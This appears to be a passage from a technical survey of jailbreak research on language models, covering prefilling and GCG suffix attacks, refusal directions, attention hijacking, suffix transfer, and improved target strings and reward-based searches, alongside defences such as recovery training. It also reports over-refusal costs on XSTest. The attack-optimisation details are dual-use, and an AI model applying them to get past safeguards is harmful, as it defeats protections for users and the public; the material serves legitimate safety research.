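The harmful openings in the recovery examples were at most 100 tokens long. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested whether the training carries over to longer ones. They prefilled recovery-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B with up to thousands of tokens from harmful answers. A model passed if a refusal phrase appeared within the next 50 tokens.

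The recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B refused about 90% of the time after 100 tokens. After 500 tokens, it refused between 47% and 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests, while the ordinary version refused at most 1.3% of the time. The training still had some effect well past the trained length, but the effect was weaker. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as an arms race in which developers train to a certain depth and attackers prefill beyond it.

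The effect was also fragile. Fifty steps of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of harmless instructions, cut the refusal rate after 100 tokens from 90% to 10%. Qi and colleagues had found that their retrained Llama-2 kept refusing more reliably than the original after harmless fine-tuning, but they measured this with plain requests. A model can apparently keep refusing those while losing its ability to recover. This matters because companies routinely fine-tune open-weight models.

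Recovery training made no useful difference to Gemma-2's resistance to AutoDAN, an attack that searches for readable prompts instead of strings of odd tokens. AutoDAN succeeded on 94% of requests to the model with recovery training and 92% of requests to the ordinary model. As with GCG, the attack prompt remains in the context throughout the answer.

Zhang and colleagues' own proposal does not change the model's weights. Every 100 tokens, the software copies the conversation so far, adds the markers that open a new assistant turn, and has the model write up to 20 tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software stops the original answer. With a 500-token prefill, this raised the ordinary Gemma-2-9B's refusal rate from around 1% or less to between 79% and 94%.

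The model had read the same harmful text in both cases, but letting it begin a new answer restored the refusal. This strongly supports the view that safety training ties refusal to the start of a turn. The method works as a defence only if the defender controls the software that runs the model, so it cannot stop someone who runs an open-weight model themselves.

### Spreading refusal over the whole answer

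Bach and colleagues instead attribute the gap to the training loss itself. They argue that it favours early tokens, because changing an early token affects everything after it, while the training signal for later tokens fades. If they are right, the gap would appear whatever examples developers used.

To test their account, they looked for tokens that the base model considers more likely than the safety-trained model does. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words, and few were harmful in themselves. When they lowered the scores of these tokens at every step of Llama-3.1-8B's answer, the success rate of a four-token prefill fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. This shows that moving a model away from its base model throughout the answer can restore refusal. It is weak evidence about why training had left the two models so close, because the same correction would work if the cause were missing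 examples. The success of recovery training suggests that missing examples are the cause, because it uses the usual loss on later tokens and still changes them a great deal.

Running two models side by side takes a lot of compute, so they also built the correction into training. One part of their loss penalises high scores for the 100 tokens that the base model favours most in harmful contexts. The other trains the model to imitate a "teacher" whose scores are 20% further from the base model's scores than the original safety-trained model's are. The table gives prefilling success rates with the full AdvBench target strings.

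| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.1% | 16.4% |

Llama-2 was the easiest of the four models to repair, so results from Llama-2 alone, including those of Qi and colleagues, may overstate how well newer models can be repaired.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) uses training data with harmful openings to teach the model to refuse even after a harmful start. It also sometimes removes the refusal direction, a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with refusing, during training, so that the model has to learn to refuse without relying on that pattern.

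A model also doesn't have to write its answer strictly from left to right. The method in *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) starts with a complete draft and repeatedly adjusts all its tokens together, guided by a second model that scores answers. Later parts of the draft can then influence the opening, so a bad start need not determine the rest. The method is slower than ordinary generation because it computes gradients through both models for every answer.

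### What the extra refusals cost

A model trained to break off its answers might also do so when the request is harmless. Qi and colleagues checked general usefulness with AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. Llama-2-7B-Chat won 51.8% of comparisons before recovery training and 49.5% after. The loss is small, but AlpacaEval consists of ordinary instructions, few of which would lead a cautious model to refuse.

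XSTest is a better test for this because its harmless prompts contain alarming words, as in a question about how to kill a computer process. Zhang and colleagues write that recovery training substantially increases refusals of harmless requests, and they report this for Llama-2. But in their Gemma-2-9B results, the ordinary version refused 14.0% of the harmless XSTest prompts and the recovery-trained version refused 12.8%. The effect seems to depend on the model and perhaps on how the harmless examples were chosen.

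Bach and colleagues' method changed scores on five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning by no more than 1.2 percentage points. The tests are multiple choice, so they would not show whether the model had become too ready to refuse.

Models can become safer without refusing more often. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) trains models to take on a safe role instead of copying the form of refusals. For most of the base models tested, prefilling raised the attack success rate much less after this training than after ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Most of the models also complied fully with more of the harmless XSTest prompts.

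Safety training can also lower a reasoning model's performance on tasks such as mathematics and coding, a drop that Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) call the "safety tax" in *SAVeR²*. They try to avoid it by calculating two gradients at each training step, one for safety and one for reasoning. If the safety update would lower reasoning performance, they remove the part that conflicts. This protects reasoning performance only approximately, and only when the steps are small. They also reward the model for stating explicitly whether a request is harmful before it answers.

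### Making the early decision explicit

In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that if the first few tokens determine the rest of the answer, developers can build the defence on those tokens instead of trying to extend refusal to all later ones. Their model starts every reply with a short assessment of what the user wants, then writes a decision to comply or refuse, and only then answers.

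Because the decision is a fixed word, a simple rule can check it. The training conversations are built from requests already known to be harmful or harmless, and the model gets a reward if its decision matches that label. In a second version, another language model judges the reply, and the defender may also redirect the user to something safe. The harmful conversations use multi-turn attacks such as Crescendo.

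The table gives the average share of safe answers on five sets of multi-turn attacks, the share of harmless XSTest prompts refused, and the score from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality.

| Model | Training | Safe answers | XSTest refusals | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 59.9% | 10.0% | 6.20 |
| | Rule | 90.4% | 20.4% | 5.86 |
| | Judge | 92.9% | 21.6% | 5.21 |
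| Qwen3-8B | Original | 46.1% | 7.2% | 6.08 |
| | Rule | 93.4% | 26.4% | 7.36 |
| | Judge | 87.6% | 16.8% | 6.96 |

Safety improved greatly, but refusals of harmless prompts at least doubled in every case. Conversation quality fell for Llama and rose for Qwen. Qwen's rise came from the reply format, because it scored 7.33 when only instructed to use that format, before any of this training. The Llama model trained with the rule still gave unsafe replies to about 41% of the attacks in MHJ, a set of human-written jailbreak conversations.

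An attacker could exploit the same design. Ma and colleagues found that inserting a decision to refuse always produced a safe reply, even before training. An attacker who can prefill the assistant turn could instead insert a reassuring assessment and a decision to comply. Struppek and colleagues' forged safety analysis worked on GPT-OSS in much the same way. In an ordinary chat window, where users can't prefill, an attacker would have to make the model write the decision to comply itself, and could use that decision as the target string for a GCG search.

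## What the suffix does inside the model before the answer begins

In Qi and colleagues' tests, GCG still sometimes worked after recovery training had nearly stopped prefilling attacks. One possible reason is that the suffix changes how the model processes the request before it writes anything. If so, the attack works because the model no longer treats the request as one to refuse, and the agreeable opening is a by-product.

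The rival account is that the suffix only supplies the opening of the answer, so it would not change how likely the model is to comply after that opening. Researchers have tested both accounts by observing the model's internal activity and by altering it.

### Attention, layers and the refusal direction

Inside a language model, every token has an activation, a long list of numbers that the model updates layer by layer. Each layer has an attention step, which is the only way information from earlier tokens can reach later ones, and a step that processes each position separately. Attention is divided into heads, and each head gives every earlier token a weight and adds up the tokens' contributions in proportion to those weights.

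The model computes the probabilities for the first token of its answer from the activation at the position just before it. In a chat model, that position usually holds a template token that opens the assistant turn. A suffix can therefore change those probabilities only by changing that activation.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for refusal in these activations. They studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the activations over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and took the difference:

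r = mean activation on harmful instructions − mean activation on harmless instructions

They computed r at every layer and at each template token after the instruction, then kept the version that best controlled refusal. This is the model's refusal direction. To remove it from an activation x, they subtracted the part of x that lies along it, where r̂ is r scaled to length 1:

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

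Removing the refusal direction at every layer and position made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse more, and one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga. Arditi and colleagues caution that the name describes only what the direction does, and that it may represent something like "harm" or "danger" instead of the decision to refuse.

They also tested how one adversarial suffix affected this direction in Qwen 1.8B Chat. They ran 128 harmful instructions alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last position before the answer, the refusal direction was strong for the plain instructions and for those with a random suffix. With the adversarial suffix, it was about as weak as for harmless instructions. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction normally attended to the request, but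 they attended mostly to the adversarial suffix when it was present. Because the test covered only one suffix on one small model, it could not show whether the effect was typical.

### The route from the suffix to the answer

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied 1,200 GCG suffixes on Google's Gemma2-2B, each targeting a single AdvBench request. The suffixes are not all independent, because they came from 300 searches and include some from intermediate steps. The researchers combined them with 741 harmful requests to make nearly 900,000 prompts. A classifier scored each answer from 0 to 1, with 0.65 or more counting as a success and 0.35 or less as a failure. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

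The researchers then added the suffixes to prompts whose answers they had prefilled with an affirmative prefix. The opening was the same with or without a suffix, so any difference in success had to come from what the model wrote next. Most of the suffixes made prefilling more successful than a row of exclamation marks did. This is direct evidence that, at least on Gemma2-2B, a suffix can do more than elicit the opening.

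To find how the suffix has this effect, Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked one later part of the sequence at a time from attending to the suffix in every layer. When the template tokens just before the answer could not attend to the suffix, almost every attack failed and the model refused. Blocking the affirmative opening from attending to it made only some attacks fail.

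Blocking the route stopped nearly every attack even when the researchers forced the answer to begin with "Sure" or with various dummy tokens, so the attacks did not fail simply because the model hadn't written "Sure". When the researchers inserted the full affirmative prefix, blocking the route still stopped more than 60% of the attacks that had worked, for most suffixes. The remaining attacks no longer needed the route once the full prefix was in place, which shows that the prefix matters too.

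In another experiment, the researchers paired 300 failed attacks with successful ones on the same requests. They copied the output of the attention step at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one, without changing the failed prompt. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded. Also copying the output at the first few answer tokens helped only slightly more. Most of the successful suffix's effect is therefore present before the answer begins.

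This copying experiment fits both accounts. The repaired run does not contain the successful suffix, although later tokens can still use the copied activity. The model still continues with a harmful answer, as expected if its safeguards were weak after the opening words of an answer.

### How far the suffix dominates the request

Because attention adds up contributions from earlier tokens, the researchers could measure how much of the total came from the suffix. For any group of tokens, they defined a dominance score at the last position before the answer:

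dominance = (sum of the group's contributions · total attention output) / ‖total attention output‖²

A contribution counts only to the extent that it points in the same direction as the total, and the dominance scores of all the tokens add up to 1. In an invented example with activations of two numbers, the suffix contributes (4, 1) and a request for a pancake recipe contributes (1, −1), for a total of (5, 0). The suffix's dominance is (4 × 5 + 1 × 0) / 25 = 0.8, and the request's is 0.2.

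Ben-Tov and colleagues used 30 harmful requests to compare 100 GCG suffixes with five other kinds of added text: random words or characters, irrelevant facts, style instructions, orders to begin with something harmless such as a greeting, and orders to begin with agreement. Averaged over the upper half of the layers, the GCG suffixes were more than 1.5 times as dominant as any other kind, and the request contributed unusually little. The researchers call this hijacking.

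The most informative comparison is with prompts that tell the model to begin by agreeing, because they request in plain English the opening that GCG suffixes are optimized to produce. The GCG suffixes had higher dominance, which suggests that they do not work merely by conveying the same instruction. High dominance does not guarantee success, though, since scores varied widely among failed GCG attacks.

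Dominance also helps explain why some suffixes are more universal than others. The researchers averaged the dominance of each of 350 suffixes over the 30 requests and compared that average with the share of all 741 requests on which the suffix worked. The rank correlation was 0.55 at layer 20, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.47 to 0.62. With 100 suffixes on Qwen2.5-1.5B, it was 0.62 at layer 21. The correlation did not appear at the first and last layers of Gemma2-2B.

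A correlation of 0.55 leaves about 70% of the variation in rank unexplained. But the pattern remained when the researchers used only prompts the model had refused, so dominance is not just a sign that an attack has already worked. A plausible reason is that when the template tokens draw mainly on the suffix, their activations depend less on which request came before it. The model could still write about the right subject, because tokens later in the answer can attend to the request directly.

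To test whether dominance causes attacks to succeed, researchers weakened it while the model was running. They took the 1% of contributions from the user's message to the template tokens that had the highest attention weights, and reduced them to a tenth of their size. The test used 1,500 GCG prompts per model, chosen so that 60% succeeded before the intervention.

| Model | Success before | Success after |
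|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60.0% | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 16.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% | 23.7% |

Scores on a test of general knowledge and on AlpacaEval fell by no more than 2.2 percentage points. The attacks were created before the change, so the experiment supports the causal claim but does not show how well the models would resist a new search designed to get around the change.

### Suppressed refusal and perceived harm

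A suffix could weaken refusal in two ways. The model might still represent the request as harmful but fail to refuse it, or it might represent the request as less harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports examples of both. Persuasive rewording sometimes made a model represent a harmful request as harmless. Other jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal, and in some cases the model still represented the request as harmful.

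The evidence on GCG is mixed. Arditi and colleagues found that their adversarial suffix strongly suppressed the refusal direction, but they point out that an earlier study found such suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harm. The results could both be correct if models represent harm and refusal separately, but the studies used different models and ways of finding the direction.

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) made a broader comparison of 25 types of jailbreak, using 352 harmful requests and four chat models. In most of the models, effective jailbreaks made the activations less similar to those for harmful requests. The size of this drop in similarity had no clear relationship with how often a jailbreak worked, so lower perceived harm cannot fully explain why jailbreaks succeed. The main measurement may also have partly captured refusal,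 because it used activations at the end of the instruction, where Arditi and colleagues had found the refusal signal. Ball and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with activations averaged over the whole prompt.

They also calculated a "jailbreak vector" for each effective type of jailbreak, which is the average change in activation when that jailbreak is added to a request. Subtracting GCG's vector while the model ran stopped every previously successful jailbreak in the test sets of three models, with 240 to 260 examples per model. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left 57% to 66% of them working.

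The effect also held in the other direction, as subtracting the vector for prefix injection stopped every jailbreak in the test on Vicuna-7B and Qwen1.5-14B, including GCG. Suffixes found by search and plain instructions to begin with certain words therefore seem to change the models' activity in partly similar ways. This does not establish that they work by the same mechanism, because any vector that pushes the model strongly towards refusal could stop many different attacks.

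Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, argue mathematically that a prompt can move a model from refusing to answering without changing how it interprets the harm in a request. They start with the small change to the input that would most increase the tendency to answer. They then remove the part that would alter the model's reading of harm, and call what is left a refusal-escape direction. In symbols, Y is the direction in the model's final activations that separates answering from refusing, and J describes how those activations respond to small changes in the input:

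refusal-escape direction = JᵀY − (the part of JᵀY that affects the reading of harm)

They tested the idea on five models and five attacks, including GCG, with 100 pairs of refused and successful prompts for each combination of model and attack. For each pair, they moved the input gradually from the plain request to the jailbreak. Nearly all of the shift towards answering lay along refusal-escape directions.

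This result is weaker for GCG than it sounds. The researchers used only the request to estimate which input changes affect the reading of harm, then added empty positions for the extra tokens. A suffix changes only those added positions, so the method always counts its effect as separate from the reading of harm, even if the suffix actually makes the model represent the request as less harmful.

### Suffixes aimed at the refusal direction

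If suppressing the refusal direction before the answer were enough for an attack to work, a search could optimize for that directly, without a target string. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, tried such a search on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They kept GCG's search method but replaced its loss with several measures of activity along the refusal direction. One covered a single layer and position, and the broadest covered every layer and every token of the prompt. Each search ran for 200 steps and produced a universal suffix, which they tested on new requests.

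They scored the answers with a list of refusal phrases and two classifiers for harmful content. The last row shows the effect of removing the refusal direction inside the model without adding a suffix.

| Method | No refusal phrase | Harmful (Llama Guard) | Harmful (HarmBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary GCG | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Refusal direction, one layer and position | 84% | 6% | 4% |
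| Refusal direction, all layers and positions | 91% | 9% | 1% |
| Direction removed inside the model | 98% | 54% | 62% |

Cakar and colleagues' conclusion that their suffixes outperform GCG depends mainly on measuring success with a list of refusal phrases. By that measure, 39% of plain requests counted as successful attacks, although neither classifier found any harmful answers among them. The new suffixes got the model to stop using its usual refusal phrases, but by the classifiers' standard they rarely got it to help.

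Removing the direction inside the model worked much better. One difference is that this removal is complete and continues while the model writes its answer, whereas the suffix search only tried to reduce the direction in the prompt. Refusal may have returned once the answer began, which would mean this model has some safeguards beyond the first words of its answer. But the suffixes may have suppressed the direction too weakly, or the model may have drifted off the subject because the new losses did not encourage an answer. Ordinary GCG also failed by the classifiers' standard after 200 steps, so the main limitation may be that the searches were too short.

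### Why suffixes transfer

The refusal direction also helps explain why a suffix made for one request can work on another. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025), the researchers ran GCG 100 times for each of 100 harmful requests on four models, giving 10,000 suffixes per model. The models were Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-1B, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. For each combination of request and suffix, they measured how far the suffix moved the activation away from refusal:

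push = (activation without suffix · refusal direction) − (activation with suffix · refusal direction)

Suppose a request for a pancake recipe scores 8 along the refusal direction and the model refuses anything above 4. A suffix that lowers the score by 6 brings it to 2, and the model answers. If a request for a waffle recipe starts at 12, the same suffix lowers it only to 6, and the model still refuses. Real models have no such sharp threshold, but transfer was more common for suffixes that lowered the score more and for requests that started with a lower score. Changes in other directions also mattered, but less, and their importance depended on the model.

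The researchers analysed 990,000 combinations per model and found that similarity of meaning between requests explained at most 4.8% of the variation in whether a suffix transferred. Adding the differences between individual requests and between individual suffixes raised this to between 61% and 79%. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but succeeded on others. This is more likely if a suffix reduces refusal in general than if it depends on the subject of its request.

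Suffixes found on Llama-3.2, which was harder to attack, transferred better to Qwen than Qwen's suffixes did to Llama-3.2. This may be because suffixes need a stronger effect to work on a resistant model.

Similar internal representations also make transfer between models more likely. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, compared 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using 33 jailbreak strategies on 313 harmful requests. To measure how similar two models were, they used 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others with the closest activations in each model, then calculated how much the two lists overlapped.

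A jailbreak's strength on one model better predicted its success on another when the two models' representations were more similar. No highly similar pair had weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. Training models to imitate another model's answers to harmless prompts made their representations more similar to that model's and increased transfer, which suggests that similarity is a cause of transfer. The study covered 33 jailbreak strategies of many kinds, so it is not specifically about GCG.

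### Whether the two accounts compete

Many of these measurements do not distinguish between the accounts. Any suffix that makes "Sure" more likely than "I cannot" has to change the activation just before the answer, and the new activation will probably look less like one that leads to refusal. We should therefore expect both weaker activity along the refusal direction and the push that predicts transfer, even if the suffix only supplies the opening. Experiments that hold the opening fixed are more decisive, because a suffix that only supplied the opening should make no difference there. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that the suffix did make a difference in such experiments.

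Despite that result, the model's safeguards may still be weak once an answer has begun. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured separate directions for harm and refusal in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, both before and during the answer. They used three attacks other than GCG. Before the answer, a role-play prompt suppressed refusal but left the harm signal in place. A prompt reworded by another language model suppressed the harm signal but left refusal in place, and a request disguised as computer code suppressed both.

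Once the model was writing a harmful answer, both signals were strong again under the first two attacks and moderate under the third. The model continued the answer anyway, as shallow safety alignment would predict. The researchers took each measurement at the token where the signal peaked for that kind of attack, so the recovery may look stronger than it was over the whole answer.

They then fine-tuned the models so that the harm and refusal directions became active together in both the prompt and the answer. The average success rate of four jailbreaks fell by a factor of about 4.7 on both models. This suggests that a better link between the two signals makes a model safer, but it does not show whether the change in the prompt or in the answer mattered more, because the training changed both.

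Both accounts can therefore be true of the same attack. A suffix can weaken refusal before the answer, making the affirmative prefix likely, and poor safeguards during the answer then let the model continue. The suffix may also weaken those later safeguards, which would explain why recovery training does not always stop GCG. Suppose that after recovery training, the pancake model has a 1% chance of giving a recipe after an agreeable opening, but a 20% chance if the suffix is also present. If the suffix produces the opening 90% of the time, the attack still succeeds 18% of the time.

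These numbers are invented, but researchers could test the explanation by prefilling a recovery-trained model's answer, adding a GCG suffix, and blocking attention from the template tokens to the suffix. If the success rate fell to that of prefilling alone, the suffix's effect before the answer begins would account for the attack success that remained after recovery training. Ben-Tov and colleagues ran this experiment only on a model with ordinary safety training.

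## Choosing a different target string

GCG's search works with any target string, so researchers can change the target and keep the search the same. If the success rate then changes a lot, the attack depends on which opening the model writes, not just on whether the opening sounds agreeable. Several groups tried this after noticing that suffixes with a low loss often failed.

### Low loss without success

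Suppose a target has ten tokens. A suffix gives the first token a probability of 0.05 and each of the other nine a probability of 0.99, given the tokens before it. The first token contributes 3.00 to the loss and each of the others 0.01, so the average loss per token is about 0.31. The model still starts with a different token 95% of the time, even though the low average makes the search look nearly finished.

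The later tokens have high probabilities because GCG computes the loss with the whole target in the assistant turn, so each token is predicted from the target tokens before it. The 0.99 for "here" is its probability after "Sure", a word the model hardly ever writes. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes a similar problem in ordinary training, where a model that always sees the correct earlier tokens can predict most of a sequence without learning to make the difficult first choice.

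A second suffix might give each of the ten tokens a probability of 0.73. Its average loss is 0.315, slightly worse than the first suffix's 0.309, so GCG would keep the first, even though the second makes the model start with "Sure" 73% of the time instead of 5%.

*AmpleGCG* (Liao and Sun, 2024) found this pattern in real searches. When suffixes failed despite a low loss, the model ranked the target token at or near the top at every position except the first, where the loss remained high. Giving the first few tokens more weight did not eliminate these failures. Conversely, *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) reports that many suffixes from the middle of a search succeed despite a higher loss. Liao and Sun therefore collected suffixes throughout the search and kept those that led to answers a separate model rated as harmful.

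Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Say No*, ran GCG for 500 steps and tested 50 suffixes at every 25th step. The suffix with the lowest loss was not the most successful one, either over the whole run or among those from the last step. To correct for this, they gave token i of a target with H tokens the weight

0.5 + 0.5 × cos(πi / 2H)

which falls from nearly 1 at the first token to 0.5 at the last. In the ten-token example, this raises the first suffix's weighted average loss to 0.38 and leaves the second's at about 0.31, so the search would now prefer the second. The published formula applies the weights to the probabilities instead of the losses. Taken literally, that would only add a constant to the loss and change nothing, so the working version presumably weights the losses.

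### Prefixes that lead to an answer

Even when a suffix produces the prefix, the model may not help. In *AdvPrefix* (NeurIPS 2025), Zhu and colleagues hand-labelled 800 answers to GCG attacks on four models. About 90% of the attacks on each model failed, but in different ways. Llama-2 mostly refused outright. Gemma-2 rarely refused, and instead gave answers that were incomplete or "unfaithful", meaning off the subject, vague or unrealistic. In the pancake example, an incomplete answer might stop after "Sure, here is a pancake recipe", and an unfaithful one might explain how to sew a cushion shaped like a pancake.

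Lowering the loss made outright refusals rarer, but incomplete and unfaithful answers replaced them, and more than 80% of attacks still failed. Prefilling the target, which amounts to a loss of zero, eliminated outright refusals but did not raise the success rate much.

They also object that "Sure, here is" is an unnatural opening for some models. When the researchers replaced "Sure, here" with "Here", Llama-3's more usual opening, GCG reached lower losses and succeeded more often. An unnatural prefix lowers the first factor in the decomposition because it is hard to elicit, while a prefix that seldom leads to real help lowers the second.

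Zhu and colleagues therefore choose a prefix for each combination of model and request. They have models without safety training write answers, using the target model to guide the wording, and cut the openings at various lengths to make candidates. They then prefill each candidate 25 times and record how often the target model gives a complete and faithful answer. They also compute how likely the model is to write the candidate before any search. The score combines the two:

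score = 20 × log(success rate when prefilled) + log P(prefix | request and starting suffix)

Suppose "Sure, here is a pancake recipe" leads to a recipe in 20% of prefilled attempts and has a log-probability of −5. A more specific prefix, "Here is a pancake recipe for four people:", leads to one in 80% of attempts but has a log-probability of −15. The second prefix scores higher, at −19.5 compared with −37.2, although the model is about 22,000 times less likely to start its response with it. With a weight of 1 instead of 20, the score would be the logarithm of the product of the prefix's probability and the compliance rate, and the first prefix would score higher. The large weight makes sense because the search can make a prefix more likely but is not designed to increase compliance after it.

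Zhu and colleagues also needed a stricter judge. Existing judges often counted incomplete and unfaithful answers as successes, which on Gemma-2 inflated the success rate from 10% to nearly 40%. The researchers used Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, with new instructions that stressed completeness and faithfulness. They prefilled its response with an affirmative phrase so that it would not refuse to assess sensitive answers.

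The table gives GCG's success rates under this judge on 50 AdvBench requests, averaged over four runs. For the first two columns of results, GCG searched for a 20-token suffix to add to the request. For the last two, it searched for an entire 40-token prompt that did not include the request.

| Model | Suffix, usual target | Suffix, chosen prefix | Whole prompt, usual target | Whole prompt, chosen prefix |
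|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 13.0% | 24.0% | 42.1% | 72.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.8% | 54.6% | 14.1% | 79.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.8% | 45.0% | 47.0% | 58.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11.2% | 42.0% | 7.4% | 51.2% |

The paper's headline result, a rise from 14% to 80% on Llama-3, comes from the whole-prompt search. With a 40-token suffix after the request, which is closer to the original GCG attack, the rate rose from 16.4% to 69.7%.

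The improvement had different causes on different models. With the 20-token suffix, outright refusals by Llama-3 fell from 45.6% to 23.7%, and incomplete answers fell from 22.1% to 4.1%. On Gemma-2, outright refusals rose from 4% to 17%, but the attack still succeeded more often because unfaithful answers fell from 67.8% to 35.0% and incomplete answers also became rarer.

The same judge chose the prefixes and scored the results, which could inflate the gains if its mistakes favored those prefixes. Scores from three other judges showed similar relative improvements, so this is unlikely to explain most of the effect. The chosen prefixes also come from the openings of real answers, so a long one may contain the start of the help the attacker wants, not just agreement to give it.

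### Safety training on familiar openings

Zhu and colleagues suspect that developers trained newer models to avoid writing the usual target or to correct themselves afterwards. Such training would protect a model after "Sure, here is" but could leave it exposed after other openings. They wrote in the abstract of their 2024 preprint that alignment "struggles to generalize to unseen prefixes", and in the abstract of the conference version that it "fails to generalize to new prefixes".

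The evidence supports the first wording better. The researchers did not have the developers' training data, so they could not tell which prefixes were new to the models. Their method also selects prefixes that work well when prefilled. If a model's compliance varies with the wording of the opening for any reason, a search through many candidates will find wordings that make it comply more often.

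Either way, a model's behaviour after one stock phrase does not reliably predict its behaviour after others. This also limits recovery examples, because developers have to construct the harmful openings themselves and the model may learn to recover only from openings like those. Zhu and colleagues suggest adding the prefixes they selected to the training data. That would cover more openings, but an attacker could run the selection again on the retrained model.

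### Penalising refusal

Any single prefix is only one of the ways an answer can begin. The model's overall chance of complying is a sum over all possible openings:

P(compliance | context) = sum over openings o of P(o | context) × P(compliance | context, o)

Ordinary GCG tries to make one opening more likely. AdvPrefix chooses openings that are more likely to be followed by compliance, but it still uses only one or a few. Other researchers have tried to account for more of the openings in the sum.

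Zhou and colleagues based their attack, DSN, on the observation that harmful answers vary widely, while refusals tend to use the same few phrases. DSN keeps the affirmative prefix as a target and adds a penalty for phrases such as "sorry, I cannot" anywhere in the response. If a refusal phrase has probability q, the penalty is −log(1 − q). This is 3.9 when q is 0.98 and only 0.01 when q is 0.01, so the search gains little by making an already rare phrase rarer. Reversing the sign of GCG's usual loss would not work, because the loss would fall without limit as the phrase's probability approached zero.

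DSN clearly outperformed GCG on Llama-2 in its developers' own tests. On Vicuna and Mistral models, both attacks succeeded nearly every time. *ECHO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) later measured success rates of 40% for DSN and 30% for GCG on Llama-3.1-8B, using HarmBench's classifier. However, DSN's success rate was 54.4% on Llama-2-7B but only 17.7% on the 13-billion-parameter version. Cakar and colleagues' suffixes showed that suppressing refusal phrases does not guarantee that the model will help.

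### Rewarding the whole answer

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, replace the fixed target with a reward for complete answers. They try to maximise

expected reward = sum over answers y of P(y | prompt) × reward(y)

where the reward is a judge's estimate, between 0 and 1, that the answer is harmful. If those estimates are accurate, the expected reward is the probability of a harmful answer, whatever its opening.

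The attack can't consider every possible answer, so each step uses at most four. The first begins with the usual affirmative prefix, the second is the model's answer under greedy decoding, and the third is a random sample. The fourth is the most likely harmful answer the model has produced so far in the search, if there is one.

The search compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others. Suppose three answers to the pancake request have rewards of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 for how fully they give the forbidden recipe. The first is 0.75 above the average of the other two, so the search tries to make it more likely. The second and third are 0.3 and 0.45 below their corresponding averages, so the search tries to make them less likely. The attack can therefore change its target as the model produces new answers.

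On 200 HarmBench requests, with GCG's other settings unchanged, the new objective raised the success rate from 35% to 73% on Llama 3 8B and from 32% to 56% on Llama 2 7B. Geisler and colleagues also attacked a version of Llama 3 protected by circuit breakers, a defence that retrains a model to disrupt its own internal activity when it starts to produce harmful text. Against this version, ordinary GCG succeeded on 2% of requests, ordinary GCG with AdvPrefix's targets on 14%, and the new attack on 23%. When the new attack began with harmful answers from the unprotected model instead of the affirmative prefix, the rate was 50%, but this covers only requests on which the earlier attack had worked.

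HarmBench's judge supplied the reward and scored the final answers, so the search could have exploited the judge's errors. Geisler and colleagues found no systematic problem in a random sample of answers. The attack also takes longer than ordinary GCG because the model has to write answers during the search. In one comparison, each step took 9.4 times as long on average. Even so, it did better on Llama 3 for most amounts of running time.

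Most of the gain seems to come from how the search chooses between candidate suffixes. Geisler and colleagues kept GCG's usual gradient for the affirmative prefix and used the new objective only to pick the best candidate at each step, which still gave a large improvement. Even choosing among random swaps with the new objective did much better than ordinary GCG.

### Scoring the reply directly

Wu and colleagues' own attack, ECHO, has no target string and needs only the model's outputs. It makes small changes to the wording of a request, such as replacing a word with a synonym or swapping two words. A small model called HarmSig then scores the replies for harmfulness, and the search continues from the prompts whose replies scored as most harmful. To train HarmSig, Wu and colleagues had three larger models rate 29,744 replies from earlier jailbreak attempts.

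They tested the value of this score by changing only the scorer in the search. The test used 100 AdvBench requests on Llama-2-7B-Chat, and HarmBench's classifier judged the results.

| Score used in the search | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 1% |
| Words from the request that appear in the reply | 2% |
| Probability of "Sure, here is" | 8% |
| HarmSig's rating of the reply | 59% |

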